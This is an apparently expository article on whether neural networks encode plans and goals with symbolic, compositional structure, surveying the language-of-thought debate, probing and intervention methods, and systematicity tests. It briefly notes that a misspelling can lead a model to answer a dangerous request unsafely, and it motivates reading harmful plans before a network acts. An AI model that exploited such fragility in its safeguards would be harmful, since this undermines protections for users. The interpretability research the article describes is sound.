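# Language-like structure in neural networks' representations of plans and goals

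## The language-of-thought hypothesis and the question it raises about neural networks

The language-of-thought hypothesis, a claim in philosophy and cognitive science, holds that thoughts are made of inner symbols that combine by rules into larger expressions, much as words combine into sentences. Philosophers often call this inner language Mentalese. William of Ockham worked out the first systematic version around 1323, but the idea then dropped out of sight for several centuries until the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* in 1975 (Michael Rescorla, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of the time already relied on inner symbols, so anyone who accepted the theories had reason to accept the symbols.

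Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and many game-playing systems, seem unlikely to contain such a language, because their designers put no symbols into them. A network learns from examples, and its intermediate results are all lists of numbers. Yet networks now do well at arithmetic, logic, computer code and ordinary language, all of which researchers have traditionally modelled with symbols. To explain this, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that training produces symbolic structure that nobody designed. If they are right, it would be most useful to find that structure in a network's representations of its plans and goals.

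### Symbols that combine

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later sharpened the hypothesis in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they argued that a language of thought (LoT) has a combinatorial syntax and a compositional semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines both terms. Combinatorial syntax means that a system has simple and compound representations, and that the parts of a compound are always simple or compound representations themselves. Compositional semantics means that the content of a compound depends on the contents of its parts, its overall structure and where the parts sit within that structure.

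The sentence "The guard by the door has the key" divides into "the guard by the door" and "has the key", and the latter divides again into "has" and "the key". Each of these pieces is a constituent, a part that contributes its own meaning and can recur in other sentences, as "has the key" does in "Ann has the key". The words "the door has" also appear together in the sentence, but they aren't a constituent because they don't contribute a meaning as a unit. Replacing "key" with "rope" changes one piece of the meaning and leaves the rest the same. Swapping "guard" and "door" keeps the same words but changes who has the key, so that the door has it instead of the guard.

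People often sum up the hypothesis by saying that thoughts are sentences in the head. This can mislead, because the sentences would not be in English and a thinker could not observe them by introspection. They also would not need ink or sound, since a row of electrical switches can encode a sentence. A network that contains only numbers could therefore still contain sentences.

Almost everyone agrees that what a person intends, when they intend to fetch the key and open the door, is complex, because it involves two things to do. Fodor claimed that the mental state is complex too. On his view, the state of intending both must have as a part a representation of the same type as the one that occurs when the person intends only to fetch the key. A system could lack such parts and still behave sensibly, for instance by having a separate state, with no parts of this kind, for each combination of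 errands.

Two more terms describe what a combinatorial system can do. Productivity is the capacity to form indefinitely many new complex representations from a finite stock of parts. English is productive because "fetch the key, then open the door" can always be extended with another "then". Systematicity means that a thinker who can think "Ann loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Ann". If a network's plans were systematic and it could represent fetching the key and then opening the door, it could also represent those steps in the reverse order. Fodor and Pylyshyn based a well-known argument for mental symbols on these capacities, but one can use the terms without accepting the argument.

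Versions of the hypothesis differ greatly in strength. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates the representational version, that thought uses structured representations, from Fodor's further view that thinking is computation over symbols. He traces the first to Ockham and opposes only the second. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) points out that the hypothesis also varies in scope, from a modest claim about the inner speech people notice in themselves to a more ambitious one that includes insects. Experiments on neural networks mostly concern the representational version, because researchers can record a network's representations directly but have to work harder to establish the rules by which it transforms them.

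### Six properties of a language of thought

"Parts that combine by rules" is still a loose standard, because maps have parts that combine too. *The Best Game in Town*, a 2022 survey of evidence from psychology by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, proposes six properties that distinguish a language of thought from other structured formats. The examples below apply each one to the plan "fetch the key, then open the door" or to something close to it.

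- Discrete constituents. The representation has separable parts for separate things. One can take the key out of the plan and put a rope in, and the door and the order of the steps stay as they were. In a picture of a brass key, the patch that shows the brass is the same patch that shows the shape, so neither comes out alone.
- Role-filler independence. A role is a position in a structure and a filler is what occupies it, and each keeps its identity when the other changes. "First step" is the same role whether fetching or opening fills it, and "fetch the key" is the same element whether it comes first or last. Maps fall short here, since moving a marker across a map also changes what the marker says about location.
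- Predicate-argument structure. A predicate applies to an argument, and the result is true or false. "The door is open", the state the plan is meant to reach, applies "open" to "the door". The structure has to be in the representation itself. A single unit that became active whenever the door was open would carry the same information without having this property.
- Logical operators. The system has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". "If the door is locked, fetch the key" needs one of them. An image can show a hallway with no guard in it, which is a way of depicting absence, but it has no separate piece that means "not".
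- Inferential promiscuity. The representations are available for drawing conclusions, automatically and without the help of spoken or written language. From "the door is locked" and "if the door is locked, I need the key", the system moves to "I need the key", and it would make the same move with any two contents that stood in the same relation.
- Abstract content. The symbol for a key can stand for keys in general, with no particular size or colour, and the symbol for opening can cover doors, jars and bank accounts.

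Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the six properties as partly independent scales on which a format can be more or less language-like, and they allow that many or all of them may not be required for a format to count as language-like. They predict that the properties cluster, so finding one should raise the chance of finding the others. They argue that because each property adds to the power of general-purpose thought, it was advantageous for them to evolve together. That reasoning does not necessarily apply to a network trained to predict text or win a game.

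A system could in principle have one of these properties without another. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in their Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe a system that could join two whole maps with "or" even though nothing inside the maps had the form of a predicate and its argument. Conversely, they describe a creature that could think "it's cold" and "there are rabbits in the park" but could not join the two thoughts with "and".

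The question of whether a given network has a language of thought therefore has a separate answer for each property, and studies that seem to contradict each other may be about different properties. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments on how language models learn rules, and concludes that the models can learn logical concepts and use them in a human-like way. If having such concepts is part of having a language of thought, some models meet that criterion. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) is more doubtful, and cites earlier findings that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do not bind variables and have limited systematicity. The same model could fit both descriptions. A network that scored badly on all six scales might still have structured representations in another format, such as a map.

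### How a neural network holds information

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight, and each unit adds up the results that reach it and passes on a number computed from the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the units compute are called activations, and they change with the input. Units come in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector also describes a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

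A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. In a transformer, every layer then reads the current vector at each token and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. Attention heads, which are parts of the network, copy information from the stream at one token to the stream at another, so the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect the words at its beginning. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Some game-playing networks have no tokens and arrange their layers differently, but their activations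 are also vectors.

The individual entries of such a vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, which would change every number in the stream but leave the model's behaviour the same. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions through the space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature (a describable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical property) as a direction, and the activation vector is a sum of the directions for the features present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. If an image network has a direction for furriness, a picture of a cat should produce an activation vector that extends far along that direction.

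McCoy and colleagues give an example with vectors of two numbers. Suppose that the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. The representation of "dogs jump" is then their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. In the general form that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses, each direction also has a strength that depends on the input, and there is a constant vector *b* that does not:

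*h* = *b* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₖ*v*ₖ

Here *h* is the activation vector, each *v* is a direction, and each α says how strongly its feature is present.

Addition ignores order, which is a serious limitation for representing plans. On this account, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum, and so do "fetch the key, then open the door" and its reverse. To distinguish them, a network must somehow record which filler goes with which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

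The hypothesis also fails for some features even where order plays no part. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models place around a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues recommend specifying a particular model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs for every claim. The advice applies equally to claims about plans, and a single experiment usually supports only a finding about one layer of one network.

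### Probes, interventions and sparse features

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. In the two-number example, a linear probe with weights 0.476 and −0.159 outputs about 1 for "dogs", about 0 for "jump" and about 1 for "dogs jump", so it detects dogs with or without jumping.

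The result depends heavily on which labels the researcher trains the probe to predict. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether a disc was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, were right 99 per cent of the time in the model's fourth layer. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network had no linear code for the board.

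Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the example, they would subtract the vector for "dogs", add a vector for "cats", and check whether the network continues as though it had read "cats jump". Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the claim that information is present with the claim that the network uses it, and their own definition has separate clauses for forming a representation and using it.

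Unlike both of these methods, sparse autoencoders do not require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the first network's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of them. People can often label the resulting sparse features. The best-known feature, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

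Such a dictionary has to be large because a network appears to represent far more features than its vectors have entries. It can do this if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A vector of two numbers, for example, has room for only two independent directions, so a third concept would have to overlap with "dogs" and "jump". Sparse autoencoders partly separate the overlapping features, but according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), there is growing evidence that simple linear methods often outperform them. A more important limitation here is that a dictionary lists features without showing how they combine.

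### Plans, goals and why their format matters

A plan here means an internal representation of future actions or outputs that helps bring them about. A probe may recover a game-playing network's next three moves from its activations simply because the board position makes those moves likely. That prediction would be evidence of a plan only if changing the representation changed the moves.

A goal is a represented state of affairs that the system's behaviour is directed at bringing about. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain "represented" in a footnote about rivers. States that represent goals are among the causes of what people do. No such state helps cause a river to reach the sea, even though it does so reliably and could be described as wanting to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a harder case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A programmer said that a rival's chess program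 "thinks it should get its queen out early". This described the program's play well, although nothing in the program represented that aim. Fodor could accept this, because he held that a system may follow a rule without representing it. By the definition above, bringing the queen out early is a habit of the program, not one of its goals.

A network can represent a state of affairs without having it as a goal. If it represents an open door, it might be registering that the door is open, predicting that it will be, or aiming to open it. Philosophers call these stances towards a content propositional attitudes. Telling them apart inside a network is a separate problem from working out the format of the content.

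The format of a network's plans determines how much work it takes to read them. A network that can carry out ten actions on ten objects has a hundred possible steps and a million possible three-step plans. If it had an unrelated code for every plan, a researcher would have to learn the codes one at a time, and a probe trained on some plans would be useless for the rest. If the plans were built from constituents, the researcher would need to learn only ten vectors for actions, ten for objects, three for positions in the sequence, and the rule that combines them. The researcher could then recognise a plan that the network had never formed, and could replace one step of it to see what happened.

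Researchers who are mistaken about the format of a network's representations can also misread its plans. A tool that detects "tell the owner" and "switch off the alarm" but not their order cannot distinguish a plan to tell the owner first from a plan to tell the owner afterward. And if a network's plan is more like a map with a route drawn on it, a search for a symbol that means "do not go through the vault" will find nothing, even if the network reliably avoids the vault.

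Elhage and colleagues observe that developers and users routinely discover abilities in large models that they did not know about, some of them harmful, even years after training. They hope that reverse-engineering networks will explain the safety problems of present systems and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful ones. Harmful plans are a good target for this work because, in principle, someone could read a plan before the network acted on it.

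## The argument that thought needs symbols, and the answers to it

In the best-known argument for a language of thought, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) tried to infer the format of thoughts from what people can think. Many psychologists had by then begun to model the mind with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people could not think as they do unless they thought in symbols. If they were right, the same reasoning should apply to any network that plans as flexibly as a person does, and a researcher could be confident that its plans had constituents before measuring its activations.

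The argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have constituents and that mental processes are sensitive to how those constituents fit together.
3. A neural network either lacks such structure or has it. If it lacks the structure, it fails to explain systematicity. If it has the structure, it is merely one way to build a symbol system.

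It follows that neural networks are not an alternative to the language of thought, though they might show how a brain implements one. *Systematicity redux* reduces the challenge to explaining systematicity without implementing a language of thought. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, warn against conflating the two halves of the third premise. The first half, that a network without the structure will fail, is a prediction about behaviour that experiments can test. The second, that a successful network merely implements a language of thought, is a claim about the network's internal workings, and partly about what counts as an explanation.

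### What the structure has to do

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a connected node labelled "A". The other has a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on it. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains the expression "A" as a physical part, but the node labelled "A&B" has no such part. The node's label looks complex, but it exists only on the researcher's diagram, and changing it would not affect how the network runs.

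A single rule lets the tape machine handle every conjunction, including "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", from which it derives "A or B or C". The network needs a separate connection for each inference, and it can have one of these connections while lacking another. Human minds don't seem to have such gaps. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence about him and one other person going there, and from a sentence about him and three others, can also infer it from a sentence about him and two others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this absence of gaps inferential coherence and treats it as related to systematicity.

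Fodor and Pylyshyn use "classical" for symbol systems like the tape machine. A system counts as classical only if it has parts and this structure causes what the system does. A network would not qualify if its plan contained a separable piece for "fetch the key" but everything downstream responded to the plan as an undivided whole. They also warn against mistaking physical parts for constituents. A representation spread over thousands of units has thousands of parts, but it has constituents only if some of those parts have meanings of their own.

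### Systematic thought and its explanation

Most parties to the dispute accept that thought is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe the alternative as a "punctate" mind, which understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". No such mind seems to have been found. Some researchers still dispute that thought is systematic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson argued in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) that language is not systematic and that thought probably isn't either. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite evidence that people often use heuristics where a symbol system would follow a rule.

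Defenders reply that a capacity can be systematic even when its use is not. Someone who has had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill may stumble over a sentence about Bill despite being able to understand it. This reply is fair, and it should apply equally to a network's lapses, but it makes the premise harder to test because one can blame any lapse on circumstances.

The second premise has more serious problems. In the classical explanation, as Goodale and Mascarenhas describe it, a symbol system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing and the other letters stand for the three people. Any system that can build this expression has the relation, the three names and a way to combine them, so by default it can also build I(b, a, c). It can also replace a with "someone" and conclude that someone introduced Bill to Claire.

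Constituents produce systematicity only by default. One could write a grammar in which only Ann may fill the first place, and the resulting system would have constituents without being systematic. To guarantee systematicity, one must also assume that the grammar contains no such restrictions. A connectionist can add assumptions too, for instance about how the connections got their weights. Robert Hadley, a critic of the original argument, inferred in 1997 that both theories explain systematicity, since each makes it inevitable once the right assumptions are in place. In *The Systematicity of Inference*, Aizawa (2003) rejects that inference because he thinks that both theories rely on arbitrary assumptions, and that a theory does not explain a fact merely by entailing it with the help of an assumption chosen for the purpose.

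Aizawa compares the dispute to the one between Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. Venus never appears far from the Sun, which must be so if it orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could predict this only by stipulating that Venus and the Sun travel round the Earth in step. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* treats an explanation as better if it is simpler and avoids ad hoc assumptions, so the question is which theory of mind needs the less arbitrary stipulation.

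The classical theory has an advantage here, because a grammar with a special restriction on Ann is more complicated than a grammar without one. Aizawa's final chapter, *Putting Matters in Perspective*, calls the outcome a partial vindication of the classical view, which explains some systematic relations in thought that its rivals do not. This does not prove that systematic thinkers must have constituents. For a trained network, the training data offers another possible explanation. If the network was trained on millions of sentences in which names occur freely in every position, it is not arbitrary that it treats them alike. This would not explain why all minds are systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, but it might explain why a particular network is.

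Even if systematicity requires structure, the structure may not resemble a sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson point out that a map able to show Boston north of New York can also show New York north of Boston. Yet a map has no smallest meaningful units, and it never expresses just one proposition, since putting Boston north of New York also puts New York south of Boston. A network that could plan a route from any place to any other would be systematic, but it could still represent the route in the format of a map.

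### Compounds without their parts inside

Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise gives networks only two options, and critics have attacked the first as too sweeping. Chalmers noted in 1993, as Russin and colleagues recount, that the case against networks rests on features that all networks share. Everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that some networks can implement symbol systems, so the argument as stated would prove that even those networks lack systematicity, which is absurd. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that connectionists had never renounced structured representations and had made many attempts to build them. These objections narrow Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim to networks that lack the relevant structure, and one has to examine a given network to find out whether the claim applies to it.

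It is also unclear what a network must contain to have the structure. Van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) distinguishes two ways of building a compound. A concatenative compound physically contains its parts, as "(P&Q)" contains "P". A functional compound requires only general and reliable procedures for making it out of its parts and getting them back, whether or not it physically contains them.

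Van Gelder's example comes from logic. Suppose that the symbol for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. A standard scheme, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, codes the sequence "not P" by using these numbers as powers of successive primes:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Anyone who knows the scheme can factor 1944 and recover the 3 and then the 5, so the number preserves all of the structure of "not P". But the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5. In van Gelder's words, "representations of structure need not be structured representations". Real networks can do something similar. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jordan Pollack trained one to store sequences as patterns of activity and to recover their elements in order. Van Gelder reports that careful analysis of the patterns found nothing in them that could count as the elements themselves.

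A network can escape the dilemma with compositional representations that aren't classical, if functional compounds can support systematic thought. Van Gelder argued that they can, at least in principle. In a parallel exchange with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that only parts that are present whenever the whole is present can explain systematic thought. A central issue in that exchange was whether the constituents of a tensor product, Smolensky's vector code for structures, can be causes. Van Gelder argued that classical theorists can't dismiss the presence of the parts as a detail of implementation, because they explain behaviour by the causal effects of symbols, and an absent symbol has no effects.

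The distinction matters for attempts to read plans. A probe that recovers "fetch the key" from an activation vector shows that the vector is at least part of a functional compound, but not that the network uses that piece. How much computation the recovery takes also seems relevant. Factoring a large number takes a lot of computation, whereas a linear probe only multiplies and adds, which a single unit in the next layer could also do. So when a simple probe succeeds, it is at least plausible that the rest of the network has access to the same piece.

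### Eliminating, implementing or approximating symbols

If a network behaves systematically, Fodor and Pylyshyn would call it a "mere" implementation. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) traces this dismissal to the view that the same mental process could run on many kinds of hardware, so the details of the hardware do not matter to psychology. On that view, if networks count as hardware, psychologists can ignore them however well they perform.

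Russin and colleagues accept that a successful network might be implementing a symbol system. Networks can in principle approximate any function, including any that a symbolic theory specifies. But Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to show that such a network must be implementing one. The only way to guarantee this would be to define a symbol system as anything that behaves systematically. The claim would then be true by definition, but symbols could no longer explain systematic behaviour, as they were supposed to, because having symbols would just mean behaving systematically.

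McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativism holds that, because networks succeed, theories of cognition can drop symbols and describe network computation instead. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the same word for the more radical view that psychology can do without representations.) Implementationalism holds that successful networks must implement symbol systems. Limitivism, which goes back to Smolensky in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice, as a polygon approaches a circle when it gains sides.

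A network might plan to fetch a key and then open a door. An eliminativist would say that "first step" is at most a loose summary and that the weights and activations are the real explanation. An implementationalist would expect the plan to be a symbolic expression in numerical code, so that replacing the key with a rope has the same effect whatever else the plan contains. A limitivist would expect the replacement to work in most cases, but with small errors that depend on the rest of the plan, including the door, and can be predicted only from the numbers. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism because they have found approximate symbolic structure in a wide range of models. Griffiths and colleagues also think the truth is probably somewhere between the other two views.

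### Which level the symbols belong to

Griffiths and colleagues propose to settle the old debate with a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedures. For a pocket calculator, the computational description might be multiplication, the algorithm might be to compute partial products and add them, and the implementation is a microchip.

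According to Griffiths and colleagues, symbols clearly belong at the computational level, because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems that both people and language models have to master. At the algorithmic level, they think networks increasingly give the better account of how minds approximate those systems. People used to infer symbolic algorithms from flexible, rule-like behaviour, but that inference is no longer compelling now that networks produce much of the same behaviour.

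This lets both sides be right about something, but it concedes less to the language of thought than it appears to, because the language of thought is a hypothesis about representations, which Marr's scheme places at the algorithmic level. A network can solve a problem that can be described in symbols without having symbols itself. For example, a route-finding program may solve "fetch the key, then open the door" without representing the two steps separately. Griffiths and colleagues allow that symbols might return to the algorithmic level if someone found out how networks implement them. McCoy is an author of both papers, and the later one gives approximate symbols a central role in the networks' algorithms and representations, so some of the evidence that Griffiths and colleagues called for in 2025 may already exist.

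Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that Marr's three levels omit a fourth, the architecture, which lies between the algorithm and the hardware. An architecture is the organised set of components that enables the hardware to run the algorithm. In an ordinary computer, it includes a central processor and a memory. An early version of the framework, which Marr wrote with Tomaso Poggio in 1976, included such a level. Its omission matters because defenders of the language of thought have often dismissed neuroscience as a study of mere implementation. If an algorithm can run only on a suitable architecture, evidence about the brain's architecture is evidence about its algorithms and representations.

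Piccinini uses this to divide the hypothesis into classical and nonclassical versions. In a classical language of thought, the language-like representations and the computations over them are digital, as in a conventional computer, while in a nonclassical one they are not. Both versions need parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into the equivalent of simple sentences, which in turn combine into the equivalent of complex ones.

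Piccinini argues by elimination that brains do not have a classical language of thought. Any language of thought needs hardware that can process its representations, and in biological thought that hardware is the nervous system. He holds that neuroscientists know enough about nervous systems to rule out the kind of digital computation a classical language of thought requires. This leaves a nonclassical language of thought, in which some neural representations mirror some of the structure of natural language, and the processes that act on them respond to this structure and to many other features. Piccinini rejects the argument, made by many critics, that brains cannot be digital computers because they work in parallel. He points out that conventional computers also work in parallel at the level of their circuits.

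The conclusion does not carry over directly to artificial networks, because the evidence for it concerns neurons. Nor does running on digital chips make a network classical, since the digits encode activations and weights, not symbols for keys or doors. The network codes keys and doors in its activations, which vary by small degrees and usually mix many influences, so a nonclassical language of thought is the more natural expectation. On the other hand, Griffiths and colleagues compare the attention mechanism of transformers to the memory-addressing of symbolic computers, since information at one position can direct the network to another. Training might also produce codes that are effectively discrete. Researchers can use Piccinini's definitions to decide what to look for in such a network, but they can't use his evidence about brains to predict what they will find.

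### Tests of behaviour

The prediction that networks would fail at systematic tasks looked sound for a long time. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who study compositional learning in networks, published the SCAN test, which Russin and colleagues describe. A network had to translate commands such as "walk left" into sequences of actions. A simple grammar generated about 20,000 commands, and the networks did almost perfectly when Lake and Baroni split these at random into training and test sets. Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing "jump" from the training set, except "jump" by itself. The training set still included commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice", but the networks translated only about 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands correctly. People do well on a similar task.

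New network designs soon scored higher. Russin and others built a network in which one stream selected which part of the command to process and another translated each word, and it reached 78.4 per cent. A related design reached 98.8 per cent. Neither contained explicit symbols, so the original failure cannot have been due to a limitation of neural networks in general.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed how a standard transformer was trained, without changing its architecture. They trained it on a long series of miniature languages, each with four nonsense words for coloured discs and three for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Each exercise gave the network some examples from a new language and asked for the meaning of an unfamiliar combination. In this method, called meta-learning, the network practises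 learning languages from examples and then learns new ones with its weights fixed. The network was almost perfectly accurate on languages it had not seen, and Lake and Baroni said they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They also reported that it could not handle entirely new kinds of problem.

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the best of these networks, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, and found it much more fragile. They kept the original examples and tried 100 randomly generated queries, each under every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. One query had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should produce three blue discs followed by red, blue and red. The network got this right in 1,993 of 4,320 cases (46 per cent). It had no trouble with "blue surround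 blue after blue thrice", but the correct answer is six blue discs, so a mistake in their order would not have shown.

Other results are harder to excuse. On the same query, accuracy was 62 per cent when the colour missing from the worked combinations was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow, although nothing in the rules depends on the colour. Shuffling the examples, as Lake had suggested, raised the overall score to 64 per cent, but their order should not have mattered either. The training included only rules with outputs of two to eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without outputs of length four, it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, although its training included shorter and longer outputs.

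This seems to be a strong case against the claim that the 2023 network was systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas also claim that current networks with generic architectures do not behave systematically, but their experiments on one small network and its variants cannot establish that. They expect that people would do better on the new queries, but they did not test this.

The evidence on large language models is more favourable but less consistent. A version of GPT-3 scored 16.7 per cent on a compositional SCAN test with an ordinary prompt, and 99.7 per cent with prompts that led it through intermediate steps. GPT-4 reached 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's 2023 task. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these figures are also out of date. In their 2025 review, Griffiths and colleagues report that language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training,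 as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67 per cent of generated sentences had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. But a change in capitalisation or a misspelling could still lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request, and image models sometimes attached a property to the wrong object. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever.

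### Why behaviour leaves the format open

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. One speaker might build each sentence from two names and a relation, while another might have a list of four unanalysed items. The two would behave identically. The philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a larger case, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another knows a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence.

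Evans saw that we could tell these speakers apart by teaching them new words. If both learn one sentence containing a new name, only the speaker with the rule can then understand that name with the other nine predicates. Good behaviour on novel combinations is therefore evidence against a bare list. It does not distinguish between concatenated symbols, functional compounds and some kinds of map, which could all pass the same test. It is also hard to be sure that a combination is novel for a model trained on much of the internet, since even the invented languages of 2023 were new examples of a very familiar kind of exercise.

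Poor performance is just as ambiguous. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of grammar. A network might likewise represent the two steps of a plan as separate constituents but carry them out in the wrong order because of a fault in a later layer. GPT-3's rise from 16.7 to 99.7 per cent came from a change of prompt, with no change to the weights, so the low score cannot have shown that the model was incapable of the task. The high score does not show that the model's activations contained the constituents either, since the intermediate steps let it write some of them down.

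Evans also thought that a speaker's internal states could in principle be examined for compositional structure, but nobody could do this for a human speaker. Researchers can do it for artificial networks, and Russin and colleagues recommend this over trying to settle the question in advance. Griffiths and colleagues add that researchers need an account of when one system counts as implementing another, as well as better instruments.

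## When symbolic structure is really in a network

Researchers who report symbolic structure in a network may mean any of four things: that a probe can decode the structure from the activations, that the network uses the structure, that the structure extends to combinations the researchers didn't use to fit their tools, or that a symbolic program could replace the whole network. These claims need different tests, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

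### Four claims and their tests

Suppose that a small network steers a robot towards a key, and that it also receives an instruction about whether to open a door afterwards. Its activation vector has two entries. The first is −1 if the key is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The second is −1 for "leave the door shut" and 1 for "open the door". The network then computes

output = 1 × (first entry) + 0 × (second entry)

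and the robot turns left if the output is negative and right if it is positive.

A linear probe recovers the instruction from the second entry every time, but the network multiplies that entry by zero, so the instruction has no effect on the output. If a researcher changes [−1, 1] to [−1, −1], the output is still −1 and the robot still turns left. The probe's success therefore does not show that the robot intends to open the door.

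A powerful probe can also mislead by computing the answer itself. Given the position of every piece on a chessboard, a large enough probe could work out a strong move that the network never computed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers proposed several remedies, such as checking how much a probe can memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on how complex a probe should be allowed to be.

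Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by intervening on it, but the results can mislead. If they delete the information and behaviour doesn't change, another part of the network may have compensated. If behaviour does change, the intervention may have pushed the activations into a state that they never reach in normal operation. A causal test is still indispensable for plans, and the causal definition of latent planning in language models includes one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The robot's first entry meets this condition, because setting it to 1 when the key is on the left sends the robot right, as if the key were there.

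To test whether structure extends to new combinations, a researcher can fit a tool on some combinations and apply it to the rest. For example, they might estimate vectors for "fetch", "open", "key" and "rope" from plans that never include fetching a rope, then predict the activations for "fetch the rope". The DISCOVER method applies this idea to fillers and roles. A random split is a much weaker test, because nearly every pairing in the test set may also occur in the fitting set. A failed prediction doesn't rule out such structure, since the network may combine the parts by a different rule than the researcher assumed.

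The strongest claim is that a program can replace the network. One can test this by running both on the same inputs and comparing their answers. The two may agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on rare ones. Even if they always agreed, they might work differently, so a program could pass this test even if the claim about use were false.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

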